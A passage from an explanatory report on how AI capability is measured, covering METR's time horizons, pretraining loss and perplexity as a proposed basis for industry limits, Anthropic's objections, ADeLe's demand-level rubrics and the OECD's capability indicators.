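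### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. The AI is usually several times faster, and the horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended.

To time its tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), whereas the ordinary average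 would be two hours and twenty minutes. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task for faults.

Each AI system then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = slope × (log of horizon − log of human time)

This is the slope version of Rasch's model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. Importantly, the difficulties come from timing people rather than from the AI systems' own successes and failures.

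Suppose the fit, using natural logarithms, gives a system a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. The odds of success on a task are then the horizon divided by the task's human time.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
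| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This system's 80% horizon is only 30 minutes, and it fails a third of one-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an employer can hand over all jobs shorter than two hours. One of the method's main developers points out that some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, in a note on the method's limitations published by METR (2026).

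The 50% success rate also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time evidently leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular model, but it predicts success well over a wide range of task lengths. In early 2025, the best models succeeded on almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes and on fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours.

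### Twenty-seven hours

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's figures for November 2026. Time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

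METR needed the new tasks because its old ones had become too easy. A scale in hours has no upper limit, but any set of tasks has a longest one, and METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the earlier set. Estimates well below that were already imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Longer tasks are harder to add, because somebody has to spend days on each one or guess how long it would take.

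The 27 hours also apply only to work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the more open-ended tasks in the same update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

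Even among tasks with clear answers, horizons differ greatly between fields. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The limitations note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A time horizon therefore has to be reported with the kind of task it covers, just as a percentile has to be reported with its population.

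### Whose hours?

METR fits a separate curve for each AI system, so a new model's results can't change an old model's horizon. This is an advantage over the Epoch index, where every new result can shift the other scores. METR's horizons do change when it revises its set of tasks, as it did in early 2026.

The human times, however, depend on who is timed. When METR gave contractors some maintenance jobs on its own code, its engineers, who already knew the code, were roughly ten times as fast. A job that takes the contractors five hours might take one of these engineers half an hour. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

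If insiders were ten times as fast on every task, using their times would cut every horizon to a tenth. The 27-hour horizon would become 2.7 hours, while the doubling time would stay at 3.6 months. This would be like switching from feet to metres, although at the current pace AI would reach any given horizon about a year later.

The trend would also change if the insiders' advantage depended on the length of the task. Suppose they are twice as fast as the contractors on one-hour tasks but ten times as fast on 100-hour tasks. Progress from one to 100 hours of contractor time, which is 6.6 doublings, would then be progress from half an hour to ten hours of insider time, which is only 4.3 doublings. The doubling time would be about 5.5 months instead of 3.6.

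METR could settle how much this matters by running Thurstone's experiment, timing the same tasks with two very different groups and checking whether the ratios between task lengths agree. Its comparison of engineers and contractors was a small version of that experiment. The result was discouraging, but the comparison used the kind of job where familiarity helps most. METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained, so the gap between groups should be smaller on them.

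Even among the contractors, times for the same task vary so much that using the ordinary average would raise the estimated task lengths by about 25%. METR also leaves failed attempts out of the timings. If someone gives up after six hours, that could count as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, which would also raise the estimates. METR doesn't count failures this way because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

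Those failures complicate any comparison between a horizon and a human worker. When METR applied the same 50% reading to its contractors, their own horizon was only about an hour and a half. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues more generally that we have little reason to expect people to succeed half the time on very long tasks of any difficulty. If only 30% of qualified people can finish a certain 27-hour task, an AI that finishes it half the time is already more reliable than they are. But many contractors who gave up on a task might have finished it with better pay or more time, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't show that a system is eighteen times as good as a professional.

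According to the limitations note, random errors in the timings hardly affect the long-run trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. Systematic errors are more worrying. Most of the longer tasks in the earlier set had only estimates, not human timings, and METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that if these were too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

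### Does twice the time mean twice the ability?

There is a good argument that a system with a two-hour horizon does not have twice the ability of one with a one-hour horizon, even though the horizon is twice as long.

The argument is that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. An adult who knows the multiplication tables answers 7 × 8 in a second. The same adult might need weeks with a textbook to solve an exam problem that a mathematics student finishes in an hour. In its simplest form:

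human time = e^(difficulty of the task − skill of the person)

Research on how long people take to answer test questions broadly supports this. The logarithms of the times for a given question tend to follow a bell curve, and more able people are faster by a roughly constant factor. If this holds for METR's tasks, the logarithm of time is the better measure of difficulty, and each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of ability. The exponential growth in time horizons would then be steady growth in ability.

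Treating every hour as an equal amount of progress also has strange consequences. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, has one of about twelve. That gain of about seven hours is larger than the entire gain from the first computer programs to Opus 4.5, yet it is only about 1.3 doublings.

METR's curve uses the logarithm of human time. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* finds it "a bit circular" to assume that log time is the natural way to look at ability and then discover that ability improves in a straight line on that scale. METR chose log time because models' success rates fell fairly steadily with it. That makes it convenient for fitting a curve, but, as with the Epoch index, a good fit can't show that equal steps on the axis are equal steps in ability. The same choice arises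 for rubric-based scales that use human time, such as one that uses it to grade a dimension called Volume.

Defenders of plain hours can reply that labour is priced by the hour. If a programmer charges $100 an hour, an eight-hour job costs twice as much as a four-hour job, whatever the difference in difficulty. An employer deciding what to automate may care whether a system can do jobs worth twice as much, and not whether its ability has doubled. Taking logarithms would discard the information this employer needs.

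The reply is right about individual jobs but doesn't apply as straightforwardly to horizons. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems cost a thousand hours of pay, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon measures the length of a single piece of work that can't be split up, not the total labour a system can replace.

Failures also take up human time. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour job, and a person must check the result and redo the whole job if it is wrong. If checking takes one hour, using the system saves three hours on average (half of eight, minus one). If checking takes four hours, it saves no time. Doubling the horizon may therefore add a lot of economic value or very little, depending on how easy the work is to check.

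OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, produced an awkward result for the use of human working time as a unit. A job's price should be a fair guide to how many hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. METR's limitations note leaves this unexplained.

### How to score a prediction

A language model works by predicting text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator looks up the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next and takes the negative logarithm:

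loss on one token = −ln(probability given to the correct token)

If the model was certain and right, the loss is zero. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.69, so the average loss is about 0.5 nats per token. (A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms, and base-2 logarithms would give bits.)

Perplexity expresses the same result in another form:

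perplexity = e^(average loss)

A loss of 0.5 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.65, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 1.65 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Researchers often call the loss "log-perplexity", and they usually mean this number when they compare models' perplexities.

Predicting text can require a lot of understanding. If a text contains a program that sorts the numbers 3, 1 and 2, followed by its output, a model has to work out what the program does to predict 1, 2, 3. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large dataset. Pachocki also describes this predictor as a compressor, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits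 are needed to store it. Loss resembles Kolmogorov complexity in this respect, but a computer can calculate it.

Prediction error has a true zero, but no model can reach it, because none could predict every name and number a writer might choose. Some loss will always remain, and nobody knows how much. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and that of a recent model at about 0.76. If the lowest possible loss on the same text is 0.6, the newer model has removed 59% of GPT-3.5's avoidable loss. If it is 0.3, the figure is only 33%.

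### No test-takers, but a text

An evaluator can calculate a model's loss without testing any person or other model, whereas a time horizon requires measuring how long people take to complete the tasks. But calculating loss requires text that the model hasn't seen in training, and the result depends heavily on what that text contains.

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, note that researchers commonly report a single perplexity for a collection of text that mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark measures models separately on 546 domains of English and code. The mix of text can change which model scores best, just as the mix of easy and hard items can on a test. A model that leads on a collection made up mostly of code may fall behind on one with more news articles.

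A model's average loss per token also depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "horsepower" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39 nats. Another splits it into "horse" and "power" and gives each a probability of 0.5. Its total loss on the word is the same, but its average per token is 0.69 nats. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns that changing the vocabulary size alone can lower perplexity. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem.

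### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but not trained further. The losses were measured on code from OpenAI's own software that was kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, which are converted here into perplexities and into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token.

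| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

GPT-3.5 often failed at school algebra, and the model in the third row contributed to research mathematics. The difference in their losses corresponds to a rise from 37% to 47% in the typical probability assigned to the next piece of code. Nobody could have worked out from the definition of a nat what a loss of 0.76 makes possible. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on this axis. OpenAI extrapolated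 its forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 from what happened at earlier values.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown. At the new rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

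The slow period was not very steady, however. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were released within about a year of each other, but the fall between them equals more than three and a half years at the fitted rate. Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the speed-up happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line is largely catching up, and extending it far into the future would be unwise.

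The measurement may also explain part of the shape. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that there was little test text. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for the larger vocabulary it adopted with GPT-4o. Larger vocabularies tend to pack more text into each token, which raises the loss per token. An uncorrected change would therefore have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4 and made the years before 2026 look flatter than they were.

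The Epoch index and METR's own capability index don't show the same break in 2026. On December 5, METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens to reason before answering. This affects their benchmark results, but OpenAI reports that such reasoning doesn't lower perplexity.

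### A proposed limit on AI progress

Pachocki published the record to propose a use for it. AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure and describe it as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be, who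 would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The comparison with IQ is unfortunate because an IQ depends on other people's results. A loss threshold of 0.70, unlike a limit on IQ or leaderboard rank, stays fixed when competitors release better models. But the proposal is about how far AI exceeds people, which loss alone does not measure. To express "somewhat beyond the best human experts" in nats, someone would have to find out what models at each loss can do and compare that with what people can do.

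### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The biggest limitation is that loss covers only pretraining. Companies then teach the model to solve problems and write software through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures illustrating how much this can add. The losses are OpenAI's, and the last column is an index of general capability that Anthropic uses.

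| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also differ in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. The order of the models is enough to show that lower loss doesn't always mean higher capability, so it matters little here whether the index has equal intervals.

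Kaplan also objects that companies can shift the number by changing the training data or the format of the test. Under a limit, they would have an unusual incentive to make their models look worse. A company near the threshold could exclude code resembling its own from the training data, which would raise the model's loss on the test without making it much less capable elsewhere.

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

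Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence on how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with equally good base-model perplexity still improved on the Epoch index 52% as fast as the best open models did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. If it carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, especially if companies responded to a cap by putting all their effort into the other methods.

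The numbers aren't comparable between companies either, because each company measures loss on its own code. Only the slopes of the curves can be compared, and even those depend on the text. An outside evaluator could fix this by running every company's base models on one secret collection of text and reporting the loss per character. This would not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan therefore wants companies to track several other things, including models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. To measure any of these, evaluators again have to set tasks and decide how demanding each one is.

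## How do written demand levels give each AI system its own score?

Teachers often mark essays with a rubric, a written description of what work at each grade looks like. Raters can also use a rubric for test questions, comparing each question with the descriptions to give it a demand level, a number for how much of one ability the question requires. Evaluators can then estimate a system's ability from its own right and wrong answers to the rated questions.

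*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

### Eighteen rubrics

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, one for each dimension on which an item can be demanding. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make an item harder without requiring more reasoning or knowledge.

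Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), and illustrates each level with example items, usually three. The table gives short extracts from the logical reasoning rubric and the school stages from the natural sciences rubric, with one example per level.

| Level | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of natural sciences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: naming the capital of Austria | None: calculating the cost of groceries |
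| 1 | "basic logical relationships": if today is Monday, what day is tomorrow? | Elementary school: the parts of a plant |
| 2 | "basic syllogistic reasoning": all mammals are warm-blooded and whales are mammals, so whales are warm-blooded | Middle school: the water cycle |
| 3 | "multi-step logical deductions": everyone in a red shirt is over 30 and nobody over 30 likes ice cream, so can someone in a red shirt like it? | High school: Newton's laws of motion |
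| 4 | "complex chains of logical deductions": finding an order for seven albums that meets five conditions | Undergraduate: molecular orbital theory |
| 5+ | "intricate deductive chains": deciding whether a vote is valid under nested rules about three committees | Graduate: string theory |

Raters score each item separately on every rubric, so an item can be very demanding in one respect and undemanding in another. In one olympiad problem, the solver must find the smallest possible number of pieces when a polygon with 2,019 sides is cut along 2,019 of its diagonals. The problem is an example of level 5+ in logical reasoning but of level 1 in spatial reasoning, because the spatial rubric counts only the spatial thinking that a solver can't avoid. Similarly, the knowledge rubrics don't count reasoning, so a question about string theory is at level 5+ for natural sciences even if answering it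 takes only recall.

Levels should also be comparable across rubrics, so that level 4 in logic is about as demanding as level 4 in chemistry. Zhou and colleagues therefore spaced the levels using a rough rule based on the share of people who could solve an item.

### A language model as the rater

The items come from 20 existing benchmarks, which include law school admission questions, olympiad mathematics, chemistry and medical calculations. After removing faulty, ambiguous and hard-to-mark items, Zhou and colleagues had 16,108 left. Rating each item on 18 rubrics required 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single rubric, so one person would have needed about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate them all.

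GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated the items instead. For each rating, it received one complete rubric and one item, with instructions to reason step by step and end with a whole number from 0 to 5.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items per rubric, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings were two or more levels apart, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. This was slightly higher than the agreement among the people before their discussion, which was 0.83.

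This is a mild version of Thurstone's experiment with two groups of sorters. The five human raters had all co-written the paper, so they probably read the rubrics in much the same way. A group of teachers from several countries might agree less. Even among the five, cultural differences affected some ratings, especially for knowledge.

### What makes an item hard besides ability

ADeLe has three control dimensions, which help evaluators recognise when a system has succeeded or failed for reasons other than its reasoning or knowledge.

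Atypicality measures how unlikely it is that a system has already encountered the item or one very like it. A model that solves a famous riddle may be reproducing a memorized answer, so its success is weak evidence of reasoning. In the rubric's examples, 2 + 2 is at level 0, adding two five-digit numbers is at level 2, and adding a 16-digit number to a 17-digit number is at level 3. Level 5+ is for tasks with no close precedent, such as designing 20 Formula 1 circuits in the shapes of constellations.

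GPT-4o rates atypicality from an item's text, without searching any training data. The rating can also go out of date, because an item becomes more familiar to later models once its benchmark is online, even though the reasoning it requires stays the same. The rubric reserves level 5+ for tasks that do not appear in standard tests or benchmarks, so a strict rater could not give that level to any item in this collection.

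Volume measures how long a fully competent person would need to read and complete the item. Level 1 runs from one second to one minute, level 2 runs from one to ten minutes, and the time limits rise tenfold with each later level. Level 5+ starts at 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, so METR's longest tasks, at 27 hours, would belong there.

Volume matters because test designers can make an item harder by combining many easy ones. A system that gets simple additions right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of passing an item that requires ten correct additions. Checking 2,000 simple geography exercises is at level 5+ for volume but requires little knowledge of geography. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions are similarly difficult because they combine many easy steps.

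Unguessability is the chance that a random guess would be wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options and 90% for one with ten. GPT-4o counts the possible answers, including unstated ones, instead of rating unguessability from 0 to 5. For example, "On what day of the week does the event start?" has seven possible answers. Open questions count as unguessable. Unguessability is not one of the 18 demands, because a system that knows the answer doesn't need more ability to choose from ten options than from four.

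### From marked answers to an ability

If a system fails an item that combines primary-school biology with very intricate logic, we learn little about its knowledge of biology. To estimate one ability at a time, Zhou and colleagues use only items on which no other dimension has a higher level than the one being measured. At level 2, for example, they keep items rated 2 on that dimension and no more than 2 on any other.

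Three items illustrate the rule, all at level 2 for identifying relevant information. A question about a population has no higher rating on any other dimension, so it counts towards identifying relevant information. A question about Baron Todd is at level 3 for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality, so it counts towards those three dimensions. A medical calculation for a 58-year-old man is at level 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, so it counts only towards that dimension.

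Items that require just one ability would give cleaner results, but they are rare. Covering every combination of levels on 18 scales would take more than 100 trillion items.

The next step is to calculate the system's success rate at each level and plot it. The result is a characteristic curve, which shows how success falls as items become more demanding. Zhou and colleagues smooth it by fitting a logistic curve:

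log-odds of success = slope × (ability − demand level)

METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of the demand level. Ability is the level at which the system succeeds half the time. Suppose a system gets these results:

| Demand level | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 91% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 79% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 33% | −0.7 |

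The log-odds of success fall by about 1 per level, so the slope is about 1. They reach zero, a 50% chance of success, at about level 4.3, which is the system's ability. The system still fails 43% of the items at level 4 and 21% of those at level 3.

Two systems with the same ability can also differ in reliability. Suppose both have an ability of 4, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of ½. At level 2, the first succeeds 98% of the time and the second only 73%. At level 5, the second succeeds more often, 38% of the time compared with 12% for the first.

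In practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the fitted curve from level 0 upwards. In the example, this gives 4.31, almost the same as the 50% point. The two measures differ more for very weak systems. A curve with a slope of 1 might cross 50% at −1, an odd value for an ability, but the area under it is 0.3.

A system that solves most level-5 items has an ability above 5, which the evaluator can only estimate by extending the curve past level 5. If the success rate at level 5 is 73%, the estimate is 6 with a slope of 1 but 7 with a slope of ½. Zhou and colleagues limit such extrapolation by assuming that every system's success rate falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumed point half the total weight in the fit.

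The fitted curve doesn't correct for lucky guesses either. Suppose the system in the table can solve 33% of level-5 items and guesses on the rest. If every item had four options, it would score about 50% at that level, and its ability would appear to be 5 instead of 4.3. The real effect should be smaller, because many items are open questions and others have up to ten options.

Zhou and colleagues intend each dimension to be a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. Zero means that an item requires none of the ability. They also want an item at level 6 to be twice as demanding as one at level 3, which they interpret as halving the log-odds of success. But on the logistic curve they fit, doubling the level from 2 to 4 lowers the log-odds by far more than half, from 2.3 to 0.3 in the table. Equal steps in level change the log-odds by equal amounts, as on an interval scale, but only because the formula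 assumes it.

Repeating the procedure for every dimension gives a profile of 18 abilities. Suppose a system's abilities on four of the dimensions are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item's demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the item requires level 4 on the second dimension, where the system's ability is only 2. Zhou and colleagues tested how well demand levels predict success for 15 language models.

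### Repeating the hardest items

One of those models was Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. About 3,785 items passed the filter for knowledge of natural sciences. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability score was 4.3.

Zhou and colleagues consider repeating each of the 699 items at level 5 five hundred times, which would give a test with about 350,000 hard items and only about 3,100 easier ones. The model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. The fitting procedure gives the same weight to every level with at least 100 items, so the copies would not shift the fitted curve towards the results at level 5.

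Benchmark designers do something similar, if less extreme, when they replace a nearly solved test with a harder one. A reader who saw only the average scores might think models had gotten worse.

A copied item is exactly as hard as the original, but a new item with the same rating may not be. Suppose a tester adds many level-4 science items that also require level-4 logic, which the filter allows. If the success rate at level 4 then drops from 57% to 45%, the point at which the system succeeds half the time falls from 4.3 to about 3.9. Ability therefore doesn't depend on how many items each level has, but it still depends on whether items with the same rating are about equally hard.

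### Why one system's results are enough

An item response model needs results from many subjects because it has to estimate the items' difficulties as well as the subjects' abilities. With results from only one system, an evaluator can't tell whether the system failed an item because the item is hard or because the system is weak. In ADeLe, the raters have already set the difficulty, so the evaluator only has to find two numbers for each dimension, the position and slope of one curve.

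In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues contrast their method with Burnell's and Ilić's factor analyses of language models. Those researchers needed results from many models and had to interpret each factor afterwards. Rubrics define each dimension before anyone tests a system, and the definitions stay the same whichever models are tested.

A new model therefore cannot change an old model's score, although it can on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Adding harder items should have little effect on older systems' scores. For example, the system with an ability of 4.3 would solve only about 6% of items at level 7, which is close to what its existing curve implies.

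Other systems still affect which items are in the test. Zhou and colleagues chose only benchmarks on which the leading models of the time scored below 75%, so the collection has few very easy items for measuring weak models. Later versions could fill this gap and add levels above 5. On the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites other researchers to rate new benchmarks and extend the rubrics.

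### From testing tasks to testing abilities

The case for measuring abilities is older than language models. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016), based on a 2014 lecture, distinguished task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation. Most AI researchers built systems for particular tasks, such as playing chess or planning deliveries, and tested how well the systems did them. Hernández-Orallo considered this appropriate for specialised systems, although it often revealed more about the designers than about the machine. For example, one could credit Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to its researchers, who had the help of a powerful computer. A general system should handle problems that nobody built it for, so its evaluators need to know its abilities.

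General-purpose language models have made the distinction much more pressing. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody can test a model on everything its users will ask. Their requests may be easier or harder than the problems in any benchmark. An ability estimate can apply to a new task if somebody has rated the task's demands.

Researchers in education had already developed ways to rate demands. One scheme rated exam questions at five levels on each of five dimensions, including complexity, abstractness and the strategy a candidate needs. In 2021, Tolan and colleagues published rubrics for deciding whether a task at work or in an AI benchmark requires a given ability. Zhou and colleagues adapted seven of these rubrics, split some into rubrics for narrower abilities, replaced the yes-or-no answers with levels, and added the knowledge and control dimensions.

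The way ADeLe summarises a curve also has a precedent from 2021, when researchers proposed separate measures of capability and generality for a single person, animal or machine. Capability is the area under the characteristic curve, just as ability is in ADeLe. Generality measures how consistently the subject solves easier problems before failing at harder ones. Its calculation starts from the average difficulty of the problems that the subject solves, with every difficulty counted equally:

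spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved problems − capability))

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Consider three systems facing problems with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10.

| What the system solves | Capability | Average difficulty of solved problems | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6, nothing above | 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
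| Half of the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

All three systems have the same capability and would score 50% on the whole test. We can predict exactly which problems the first will solve from their difficulty, but difficulty doesn't help us predict which ones the third will solve. The third might solve one kind of problem at any difficulty and fail at every other kind.

The researchers found such specialists when they applied the measures to the results of 48 people and 12 computer programs on the C-test, Hernández-Orallo's letter-series test with computed difficulties. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series but failed simple ones that followed a different kind of rule.

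Capability and generality can vary separately in people too. On the C-test, more capable people tended to be somewhat more general (correlation 0.36), but among 496 people who solved mazes, the two were almost unrelated (0.03).

Neither measure requires results from other subjects, as long as the difficulties come from the problems themselves. Both depend heavily on how the tester defines difficulty. In the 2021 study, a group of programs for classifying flowers looked quite different when the researchers changed the measure of difficulty.

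### The OECD's five levels

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a coarser set of written levels in 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators rate whole systems instead of individual test items. The nine scales have five levels each and cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence.

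The levels come from expert judgement. For each scale, a group of specialists chose the dimensions that seemed most important, reviewed existing tests or example systems, and described how a system typically progresses. For the language scale, three specialists chose six dimensions: the meaning and style of the language, the forms it can take (such as speech and text), the number of languages, and the system's knowledge, reasoning and learning. They reviewed half of the about 40 types of task that researchers commonly use to test language systems, and matched typical tasks to levels. For example, keyword search is at level 1 and essay scoring is at level 3. A level-3 system "reliably interprets and generates correct meanings", but the description doesn't define "reliably" with a success rate.

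Each OECD level combines several dimensions, so systems with very different abilities can receive the same rating. The OECD put both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's AIBO robot at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT had a strong memory for social information but no body, while AIBO had a body but was worse at solving social problems. An ADeLe profile scores such dimensions separately.

Some descriptions also mix what a system can do with how its developers built it. Level 4 in language requires that developers can update the system to a major new version without significant changes to its architecture. Two systems that gave identical answers to every question could therefore be at different levels.

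In problem solving, the levels depend more on how a problem is presented than on how hard it is to solve. Problems stated in precise technical terms are at level 1, and mathematical word problems in everyday language are at level 3. A school word problem can therefore rank above an equation that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. This ordering partly reflects the history of AI, since early programs needed people to translate messy situations into formal terms. It is much less suitable for rating a system that already understands ordinary language and is working on research mathematics.

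The ratings published with the indicators date from the time of ChatGPT 4o and do not describe today's leading systems. The OECD issued the indicators as a beta version and expects to revise them with AI researchers and psychologists. The indicators cover vision and robotics, which the first version of ADeLe leaves out because all its items are text.

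## Do scores based on demand levels explain and predict performance?

A written scale is useful only if systems fail more often on the items it marks as more demanding. To test this for ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues gave its 16,108 items, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Scores ranged from 10% of items solved by OpenAI's Babbage-002 to 84% by its o1. Today's leading systems are far stronger than o1.

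### One level apart

All the results depend on the ratings. GPT-4o's agreement of 0.86 with the human consensus is less exact than it sounds, because the index compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ratings. On a six-level scale, two raters who differed by one level on every item would still score about 0.83.

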